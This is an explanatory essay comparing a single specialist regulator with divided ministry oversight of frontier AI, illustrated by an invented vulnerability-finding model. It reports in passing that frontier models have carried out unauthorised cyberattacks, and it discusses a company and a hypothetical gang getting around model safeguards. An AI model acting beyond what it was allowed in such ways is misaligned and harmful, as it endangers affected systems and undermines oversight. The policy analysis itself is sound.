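# Whether one specialist regulator or several ministries should oversee frontier AI

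## What a government decides when it assigns oversight of frontier AI

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, such as writing software, summarising a patient's records and planning a supply route. A government that wants to oversee these models has to choose who will do it. It can create one expert authority for the technology, leave each ministry to deal with AI in its own field, or put one agency in charge and require it to consult the rest.

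A ministry is a government department under a political head. The term also covers US departments, such as the Treasury, which have agencies inside them. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for an industry, and it may be part of a ministry or separate from one. A body's jurisdiction is the range of matters over which it has legal power. For example, a bank supervisor has jurisdiction over banks, but often not over the companies that write their software.

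A dual-use technology, such as nuclear fission, has both civilian and military uses. Frontier models are dual-use because the same skill lets them repair a hospital's software and break into an enemy's computer systems.

### Where the frontier lies

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sorts definitions of the frontier by what they measure and finds no agreed one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a more exact definition, which covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide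 use for at least 12 months.

Definitions like these reflect people's concerns, but they are awkward in law because a developer cannot be sure before training how its model will rank. Legislators have tended to use computation instead, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one of 10^26 for what it called "dual-use foundation models"; *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives both figures. California's law on frontier developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, also uses 10^26. It includes the computation used in later modifications of a model and reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

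Deciding which models count as frontier AI is itself a power, and governments give it to very different bodies. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definition each year and recommends changes to the legislature. At the federal level, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. The director uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to determine which are "covered frontier models". The two bodies could easily end up with different lists. For example, a model with worrying skills in biology but mediocre ones in hacking might never appear on the NSA's list.

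### The separate functions of oversight

"Oversight" is one word for several jobs:

- setting standards, which means deciding what developers must do and how much risk is acceptable;
- testing models, to find out what they can do and whether their safeguards hold;
- permitting a release, or stopping one;
- investigating incidents after something has gone wrong;
- penalising developers or users who break the rules.

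One body doesn't have to do all five. Camacho and Glicksman (2013), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, distinguish jurisdiction by subject matter (air, water, banks) from jurisdiction by function, and they complain that reformers focus on subject matter and neglect function. Their wetlands example shows how finely functions can be divided. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers share responsibility for the guidelines on filling in wetlands, but the Corps alone issues the permits, and the EPA has a limited power to override it. The US Geological Survey produces research that other agencies rely on but regulates nobody.

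California's AI law has a similar structure. Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, so the state leaves much of the standard-setting to the companies. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General enforces the civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, but doesn't need any official's approval to release it. The White House order goes further and expressly disclaims any mandatory licence.

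Proposals now before US legislators divide the work differently. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards, government and independent experts run the tests, and independent auditors verify compliance before release. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the best option might be to keep the government's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise and give the legal powers to a separate regulator, partly because companies might cooperate less freely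 with testers who could also punish them.

Choosing between one regulator and many involves several smaller choices. A government can centralise testing while leaving penalties spread across ministries. It can also set up an institution and leave some of the oversight work undone. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public documents up to August 2026, so it would miss anything that governments do in secret.

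Merging agencies does not necessarily remove overlap between their responsibilities. Camacho and Glicksman distinguish three properties that reformers tend to conflate: how centralised authority is, how much it overlaps, and how far agencies must coordinate. In 2012 President Obama proposed combining six trade and business agencies into one department to end duplication, but on paper the responsibilities of its four divisions still seemed to overlap. Dividing tasks more clearly among the six existing agencies might have reduced the duplication without a merger.

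### Three ways to assign the authority

Most proposals come close to one of three forms. The table gives each in its pure state.

| Form | Who decides | Whom the decider must consult | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single specialist regulator | One expert authority, whatever sector uses the technology | Nobody by default, though it may seek advice | No other agency |
| Divided jurisdiction | Each ministry or agency, for the part that falls under its own laws | Nobody, unless a law or agreement adds a duty | No agency outside its own field |
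| Lead body | One agency makes the final decision or runs the process, while others keep defined roles | The agencies that the law names | Nobody, if the duty is only to consult; a named agency, if its agreement is necessary |

Courts and legislatures keep their usual powers in every row.

The last two columns cover coordination duties, which are legal or formal obligations for one agency to consult another, share data with it, answer it by a deadline or obtain its agreement. The strongest is concurrence, which requires another agency to agree before a decision takes effect. Consultation is much weaker. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director and several other officials when designating a covered frontier model, but the NSA's director can go ahead even if they object.

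An approval requirement works differently, as US car emissions rules show. California may set stricter standards than the rest of the country only if the EPA grants it a waiver. In 2019 the EPA and the federal road-safety agency revoked the state's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. California lost the permission its rules depended on, even though its expertise and its pollution problem had not changed. Camacho and Glicksman criticise the revocation in *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

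A government also chooses where to place the oversight body. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, lists three locations: a new standalone agency, an office inside an existing department, and a unit in the President's executive office, which could not regulate directly. A lead body could sit in any of them.

### Models and their uses

Model-level oversight concerns an AI model and its developer, before and apart from any particular use. One model-level question is whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. Use-level oversight concerns an AI system in a particular setting, such as medicine, banking or policing. One use-level question is whether a hospital may rely on a model to read X-rays, and the answer may be no even if the model passed every test of dangerous capabilities.

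Much existing AI governance regulates how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines and similar instruments and found that 25 of them govern a single sector, such as finance or health. All 25 come from ten of the jurisdictions, and the other ten rely on general AI instruments alone. Sector rules have a practical advantage because they can build on existing supervision. In the study's example, a financial regulator writes to the firms it licenses, which it already has on its register and supervises through an established channel, and it already has a mandate to prevent the harm in question. That supervision doesn't extend to a developer without a financial licence, however many banks use its model.

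The choice between one regulator and several is often mixed up with the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats the two kinds of regulation as complementary and recommends rules for frontier developers as well as rules on uses. A government that accepts this still has to decide whether the same body should write both sets of rules.

Three kinds of failure come up whenever governments divide or combine authority. A gap is a risk that no agency has the power or the duty to address. An overlap is a risk or product over which two or more agencies have power, which may provide a useful second check or duplicate paperwork. Capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which recommends improvements to how federal agencies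 work, finds overlapping and fragmented powers in virtually every sphere of US regulation, from border security to food safety. It also considers it plausible that closer coordination makes it harder for interest groups to capture agencies or play them off against each other.

### Why the question is open in late 2026

Frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the main American response so far is a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In March the White House had urged Congress, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise. A White House task force now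 has 120 days to report, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Its co-chair Scott Kupor suggested to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that it may recommend dividing regulation among federal agencies. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and want legislation, but they face the same question about Congress's own committees. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, while the Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, thinks that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a select panel there to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US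 Tech Policy Roundup*.

### An invented case: the flaw-finder

The three forms are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose a company finishes training a new general-purpose model, here called the flaw-finder. The company did not set out to build a hacking tool, but its own tests show that the model is unusually good at finding software flaws. It finds weaknesses in old code that human experts have missed for years, and can often write the program that exploits them.

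The abilities in this invented case are real. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns in a briefing on the June order that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities and generate working exploits on their own. The order provides for getting such models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities so they can defend themselves, and sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

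Hospitals want the flaw-finding model because they run old equipment on old software. They also need to know that an infusion pump still delivers the right dose after a patch. Banks want to check their payment systems, and their supervisor has to consider what happens if hundreds of banks depend on one model and it misses a flaw. The armed forces want to protect their own networks and break into other people's. This last aim conflicts with the others, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only while it stays open, and a hospital running the same software wants it fixed within days.

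Someone has to decide how good a model may be at finding software flaws before extra safeguards apply, and someone has to measure that ability, perhaps with classified material that health ministry staff are not cleared to see. A government might also want the power to delay the model's release, or to give hospitals and banks access before the public. Suppose that, two months after release, a criminal gang gets around the safeguards and uses the model to break into a hospital through its payments company. The health ministry, the bank supervisor and the police could each claim the investigation, or each could assume that one of the others was handling it.

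## The case for one specialist regulator

A single specialist regulator has supporters in both Britain and the United States. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single, independent statutory oversight body with the power to impose sanctions (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In the United States, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) points out in *The AI Regulatory Commission* that the country has a commission for nuclear power and an agency for the environment, and he wants a similar body for AI.

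As early as 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that frontier models needed their own standards, registration and reporting because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and those abilities are hard to contain.

### Why supporters want a single body

A general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. Its ability to write malware or help design a pathogen exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model. If some risks come from the model itself, and ministries can act only within their own fields, somebody needs direct power over the model and its developer.

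Gillian Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* why this problem is recent. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most AI systems did one narrow job, such as telling a malignant tumour from a benign one, and the state already knew the hospital or bank that used the system. General-purpose models aren't confined to one job or to users the state already knows, and most knowledge about them stays inside private companies. Hadfield compares them to electricity, where governments regulate the supply as well as the appliances. Britain has a testing body, the AI Security Institute, but Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that it has no legal power to compel a company to engage with it, or to act itself if it finds a serious risk.

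This argument supports model-level oversight, but an existing ministry could provide that. For example, the Frontier Act, a bipartisan US bill, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

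A second reason to centralise is that few people can test frontier models well, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Eighteen such people could run serious tests at one agency, but would form weak teams if split among six. Money is short too. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and changed its name in autumn 2026, gets about $10 million a year. That is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations despite precarious funding and reportedly "crumbling" offices.

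These figures show how little the United States spends, but not how many qualified people would take the jobs if it spent more. A shortage of qualified people is also a better reason to pool the testers than to pool legal authority. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, for example, recommends that Congress fund a permanent body of well-paid, nonpartisan experts to evaluate models. Such a body could serve several regulators.

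A stronger argument for one regulator is that it would put information in one place. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts only about five companies working at the frontier. If one of them discovers a dangerous ability in its model, the others' models may have it too, and their developers may never have tested for it. Only an authority that receives every company's results can spot this risk and check the other models.

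Supporters can point to June 2026, when the US government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Nobody had systematically determined that Fable 5 was riskier than its rivals. Several agencies could make such comparisons by pooling their data, but each would need legal authority to share confidential material.

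Supporters also argue that a single regulator is easier to hold accountable. When several agencies share a task, each can blame another for a failure. When one body is responsible, legislators know whom to question and citizens know where to complain. The Joint Committee wants its proposed body to be the central point of contact for concerns about AI. Independence complicates this argument, since voters can't sensibly blame ministers for decisions made by commissioners whom ministers can't dismiss.

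Finally, companies want to know which tests a model must pass, who will run them and how long they will take. Separate ministries may set conflicting requirements and deadlines, whereas one regulator can publish a single set of rules and a single timetable. In July 2026, after AI companies complained about ad hoc decisions, the Trump administration considered creating an independent body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* by Eastland and Cook. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, discusses a similar standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed shortly before. So some in the industry want a single rulebook,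 but not one written by a government regulator.

### How continuous supervision works

Many supporters of a specialist regulator want it to work much like a bank supervisor, with officials watching a few companies all year round rather than just examining each model before release. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, says this approach combines strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it.

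The law would first prohibit some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submitted to supervision. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. That suits supervision well because a supervisor also studies a company's conduct between releases.

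Developers would send the supervisor regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. The supervisor could then ask for internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. Bank supervisors usually begin by checking whether a bank manages its own risks competently, and they look at the underlying data when something seems wrong. In such cases, an AI supervisor might repeat a surprising safety test or read logs of what a model did.

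Supervising frontier AI developers takes dedicated teams. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Such teams get to know a company's technology, habits and key people. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors. The entire budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would cover 100 people at $100,000 each, with nothing left for computing power.

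Supervisors can give informal advice, require changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Companies have a reason to be open because cooperation can earn them lighter oversight. But Wills acknowledges that this discretion can leave companies unsure how to comply, which weakens the argument that a single regulator would give them one clear set of rules.

The main advantage of supervision over a check at release is that supervisors can see what happens inside the company. A developer may use a powerful model for its own research long before the public hears of it. Wills expects supervisors to learn of such advances and to monitor developers' own use of AI tools.

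Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier developers meet this test. The third condition is the most doubtful, because there is no agreed measure of a frontier model's safety comparable to the risk measures that bank and nuclear supervisors use. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that the comparison with bank supervision does not hold across national borders, and that a developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once others have copied them.

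Continuous supervision also doesn't require a single supervisor. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both supervise large US banking groups. Wills describes a way of overseeing companies that a government could combine with more than one of the three forms of authority.

### What the main proposals would create

Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, called in September for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation. Before releasing a model, developers would need certification that they could contain it, and releasing it without certification would be a crime. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, Khanna asked for an agency stronger than the Commerce Department's unit and named the federal electricity regulator as another precedent.

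Khanna then announced the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that would also ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the new agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Khanna's September list also includes legal liability and compulsory insurance for AI agents on open networks, so courts and insurers would handle some of the oversight.

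The campaign group ControlAI has published a more detailed design. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US government's AI Safety Institute, the body that became CAISI, into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would serve staggered terms, and fees from the companies could pay for the work. The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

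- a training licence, for developers planning to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model;
- a compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second;
- an application licence, for developers building products on a licensed model.

The licensing threshold for data centres, 10^17 operations per second, is low compared with the training threshold of 10^25 operations. A data centre running at exactly 10^17 operations per second would need more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the agency would license many facilities that could not train a frontier model in any practical time. An expert board could order the shutdown of dangerous models.

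Even with this agency, applications would still need approval from the relevant sector regulators. In a footnote, ControlAI accepts that Congress might leave the agency in Commerce, move it to another department, or create a coordinating body like the interagency committee that reviews foreign investment. The British version of ControlAI's proposal puts the regulator under the science and technology ministry. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the group has since drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the Joint Committee, introduced in September 2026.

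Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (Brookings, 2023) that older agencies work from statutes written for an industrial economy, and that their separate decisions don't add up to a national policy. He proposes a new agency to oversee large online platforms as well as AI. It would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough and penalise companies that broke it. Wheeler does not propose licences for models, and existing agencies would remain responsible for AI's effects in their own sectors.

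Hadfield's proposal, first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, would require the least of developers at the start. They would register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what they know about the risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Hadfield hopes the registry's staff will build the expertise for any later regulator, but expects other departments to make some of the rules.

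The proposal closest to a full single regulator comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules during a pause in advanced development and then approve advanced systems before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also monitor systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. But as a department, it would lack the independence that ControlAI and Sunstein want.

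### The flaw-finder under one regulator

The company building the flaw-finder would deal with the regulator before training began. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a suitable sequence, in which the company gives notice of the training run and submits a risk assessment covering the abilities it expects, its security and its testing plans. In time, the regulator might also have to approve the run. This early review could easily miss the main danger, because the company isn't trying to build a hacking tool and may not predict that it will get one.

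If a company's tests partway through training showed a jump in its model's ability to find software flaws, a regulator's team that followed the company continuously would learn of it then. The team could check whether the model was safe from theft while colleagues looked for the same jump at other developers.

The regulator's own testers would then measure the ability. They might need classified information, which would require some security clearances and help from intelligence agencies. ControlAI advises against putting the regulator inside the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal restrictions would make it hard for such a body to deal with American companies.

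Next, the regulator could allow the release, ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or stagger access. Wills suggests deploying models in sequence so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt. Hospitals and banks might get the model two months before the public to repair their systems. The health regulator would still have to decide whether a patched infusion pump was safe, and the bank supervisor whether hundreds of banks could rely on one model.

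If the criminal gang broke into the hospital, the AI regulator would investigate how the gang got around the safeguards. The police would pursue the gang, and the bank supervisor could examine the payments company if it had jurisdiction. If the government used Hadfield's off-switch, customers would have to stop using the flaw-finder, including hospitals and banks that used it for defence. The gang would still have any attack programs it had already made.

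### Objections and replies

If the regulator misjudges the flaw-finding model, no other agency can stop the release. A single regulator is also an easier target for political pressure. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that the Sanders–Casar agency could become politicised, since one cabinet-level body would decide which advanced systems may proceed. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* says that executive orders in 2025 removed some of the independence of the NRC, which supporters often cite as a precedent.

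Supporters reply that a government can build checks into a single regulator. ControlAI relies on staggered terms and a balance between the parties, and Sunstein relies on review by the courts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to examine developers itself and also to assign accredited private verifiers to audit them. Verifiers could catch technical mistakes, but they would do little against political pressure on the government that supervises them. Sunstein also thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress can create an independent AI commission. He suggests that the president might publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause, but no court could enforce that promise.

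Continuous supervision is particularly vulnerable to capture because supervisors spend years with the same few companies, depend on them for information and may hope for much better-paid jobs there. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges the risk and lists remedies, including moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and comparing several companies on the same issue. It also suggests dividing supervision among overlapping agencies, since an industry would find it harder to capture them all, but this remedy is incompatible with a single regulator.

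Critics also expect a specialist regulator to be too cautious. The public blames officials more for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product, and an agency that deals only with AI has few other successes to point to. Wills replies that supervisors can begin by gathering information and intervene more forcefully only if serious risks emerge. Sunstein suggests requiring the commission to weigh costs and benefits, and ControlAI would automatically approve applications that closely resemble licensed ones. Wills's approach leaves the most room for adjustment, while ControlAI's prohibitions leave much less because they would rule out any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, however useful.

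The last objection is that AI specialists may know little about hospitals, banks or power grids. Supporters mostly accept this and would leave particular uses of AI to the agencies that already regulate them. Wills warns against expanding the supervisor's mandate into areas that other regulators handle better, and Hadfield expects the registry to help those regulators build their own expertise. This concession means that one authority would no longer have power over every use of the technology. ControlAI's proposal, for instance, would require both the licence it proposes and the sector regulator's approval, but it includes no procedure for settling disagreements between the two regulators.

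## The case for dividing oversight among ministries

Supporters of dividing oversight would build on the agencies that already regulate hospitals, banks and other users of AI instead of creating a new one. If those agencies lacked staff or powers, the legislature would provide them.

US administrations of both parties have worked roughly this way. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) traces the approach to the Obama administration, which considered broad regulation of AI research inadvisable and wanted officials to first check whether existing rules covered a new risk.

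### Why supporters would rely on existing agencies

The harm a model does by inventing facts depends on where it is used. An error that may amuse a novelist could kill someone in an intensive care unit, and hospital regulators know which mistakes a nurse will catch and which will reach the patient. According to TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, therefore wants government to regulate outcomes, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, and opposes a regulator for models or algorithms. This argument is more convincing for a loan-scoring tool than for a model that writes malware, because the most dangerous user of such a model may be a criminal whom no agency supervises.

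Existing agencies also have laws they can enforce immediately, inspectors who know the industry and court rulings on what the laws mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same panel as Shneiderman that it was "crazy" to imagine that none of the government's 50 independent regulatory bodies was paying attention to AI.

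The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) rates a standalone agency as the slowest and most expensive option to set up, because it could not borrow an existing agency's personnel office, computer systems or lawyers. A standalone agency might also do such a thorough first review that sector agencies approved the result without scrutinizing it themselves.

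Existing agencies can be slow too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on AI in medical devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, the FDA could act case by case. The first plans for updating AI devices after approval appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

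Another argument is that several agencies are harder to capture or silence than one. A developer that won over the bank supervisor would still have to deal with the health regulator and the FTC. The Special Competitive Studies Project notes in a memo that US executive agencies and independent commissions cannot compel each other to take a position. It treats this independence as an obstacle to common standards, but the same independence protects an agency that disagrees with the rest. The protection is much weaker among ministries, whose heads all answer to the same president or prime minister. Lawfare (2026), a legal publication, cites the dangers of executive discretion as another reason to give outside auditors a role.

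Finally, defence and intelligence agencies hold secrets that a civilian regulator can't easily obtain. A tester may need to know how the government has already found it can break into a power grid to judge whether a model has found a new way. The White House has asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and to plan for the risks, in consultation with developers. This is a good reason to keep some testing inside those agencies, but not a reason to divide the rest among ten other ministries.

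### How an existing statute reaches AI

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, AI counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software that transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but it could fall within it if it also produced diagnoses (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

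The FDA then treats the product like any other device, placing it in one of three risk classes and expecting evidence that it is safe and effective. In August 2026 the agency suggested judging the risk of generative AI by how far the software directs or takes an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if it contained another company's general-purpose model. The FDA would not evaluate the underlying model separately.

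However, the statute excludes some software that advises doctors and lets them check the basis for its advice, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Covington notes that the August paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the approaches under discussion would need new legal authority. No medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, so this route remains largely untested for frontier models.

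Credit law applies to AI through the duties it places on lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation under it require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2023, cited in the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report on AI accountability, applied this duty to lenders that use AI. A lender can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if something else led to the refusal.

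If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of a pattern in that person's spending, the bank has to identify that reason and tell the applicant. If the model's developer can't help the bank explain such decisions, the bank has a legal reason to buy a different model. MacCarthy describes similar indirect pressure on software companies in New York City, where employers may not use an automated hiring tool until an independent auditor has checked it for bias.

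In both examples, the law applies because it already covers the purpose for which someone uses AI. The bank regulator can act on the loan decision without knowing much about the model, but credit law gives it no power over the model's developer.

### How far its supporters go

In 2023 NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable, and received more than 1,400 comments. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, recommended relying on existing sector regulators and equipping them for AI. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, wanted financial regulators to add their own requirements to flexible general principles. Johnson & Johnson, which makes medicines and medical devices, asked for rules specific to each use.

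NTIA doesn't say how many commenters took each side. Companies may also prefer regulators they already know how to deal with. The agency agreed that rules should fit the sector, but concluded that the government also needed some cross-sector capacity.

MacCarthy supports a new regulator for digital industries such as social media and search, but thinks it should deal with AI only in those industries, as any sector regulator would, and should not oversee general-purpose AI as such. The regulator could, for example, make a social media company assess the dangers of AI-generated content on its platform. MacCarthy left open whether Congress should create a separate agency to oversee general-purpose AI. By July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy (2026, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*) wanted new legislation.

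In October 2026, Scott Kupor of the White House's AI task force suggested that it might recommend dividing regulation among agencies. He has pointed to the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission as enforcers of existing law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. According to Curi, Kupor also expects independent audits reported to company boards to have serious consequences under securities law, presumably because directors could no longer plead ignorance. Legal experts warn that product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written for AI models, so the courts would have to decide how far those laws apply.

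### Ball's argument about interest groups

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) argues against a central regulator. He worries less about capture by the regulated industry, the usual concern, than about everyone else who might want to influence the regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others. A single agency with power over general-purpose models would give all of them one place to lobby for restrictions, which Ball calls a "legal chokepoint".

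A professional association might ask for a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with its members' work. Such a rule could protect the public from bad advice or just protect the profession from competition. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly because they involve political choices, and fears that a technical regulator would make it too easy to avoid settling them this way. Ball acknowledges that lobbying can distort any kind of regulation but thinks the danger is especially serious when one body regulates a general-purpose technology.

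Ministries would not necessarily resist lobbying better than a single regulator. Doctors' groups already know the health ministry well, and they may find it easier to influence than a new AI agency that many other groups are also lobbying. The advantage of dividing authority is that a bad rule obtained by doctors would apply only to medicine, whereas a central regulator could restrict the model itself, which would affect every user.

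Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, compete to certify frontier developers, so this plan doesn't give the job to ministries either. Joining would be voluntary and would protect developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball rejects relying on use-level rules alone, using the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might have little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000.

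### The flaw-finder under several ministries

If oversight were fully divided, the company training the flaw-finder might not have to tell any ministry about it, because the company isn't a bank or a hospital and its model doesn't yet have a regulated use. An intelligence agency might hear of the model and ask to test it against software flaws that the agency keeps secret, but the company could refuse unless a law required it to cooperate.

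If the tests alarmed the intelligence agency, it would need another agency with the power to delay the release. Export-control officials might have that power, as the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 showed, but they would be using a law about foreign access to deal with a danger that also exists at home.

After release, the health regulator could ask the infusion pump's manufacturer for evidence that a patch was safe, because the pump is a medical device. The regulator's staff know how to judge whether such a patch is safe. The software that looks for security flaws would probably not count as a medical device, since it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

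A bank supervisor could find out how many banks depend on an AI model, but might never learn that hospitals and water companies depend on it too.

The defence ministry could use the model to find flaws and keep some of them secret, so the health ministry might not know that hospitals needed to fix them. If it found out, neither ministry could overrule the other, so the head of government would have to decide.

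After the criminal gang's break-in, the police, the bank supervisor and the health ministry could each investigate their own part of it. A consumer protection agency could investigate the developer if it had made misleading claims about its safeguards. But no agency would have a duty to find out whether the gang's trick also worked on other companies' models.

### Objections and replies

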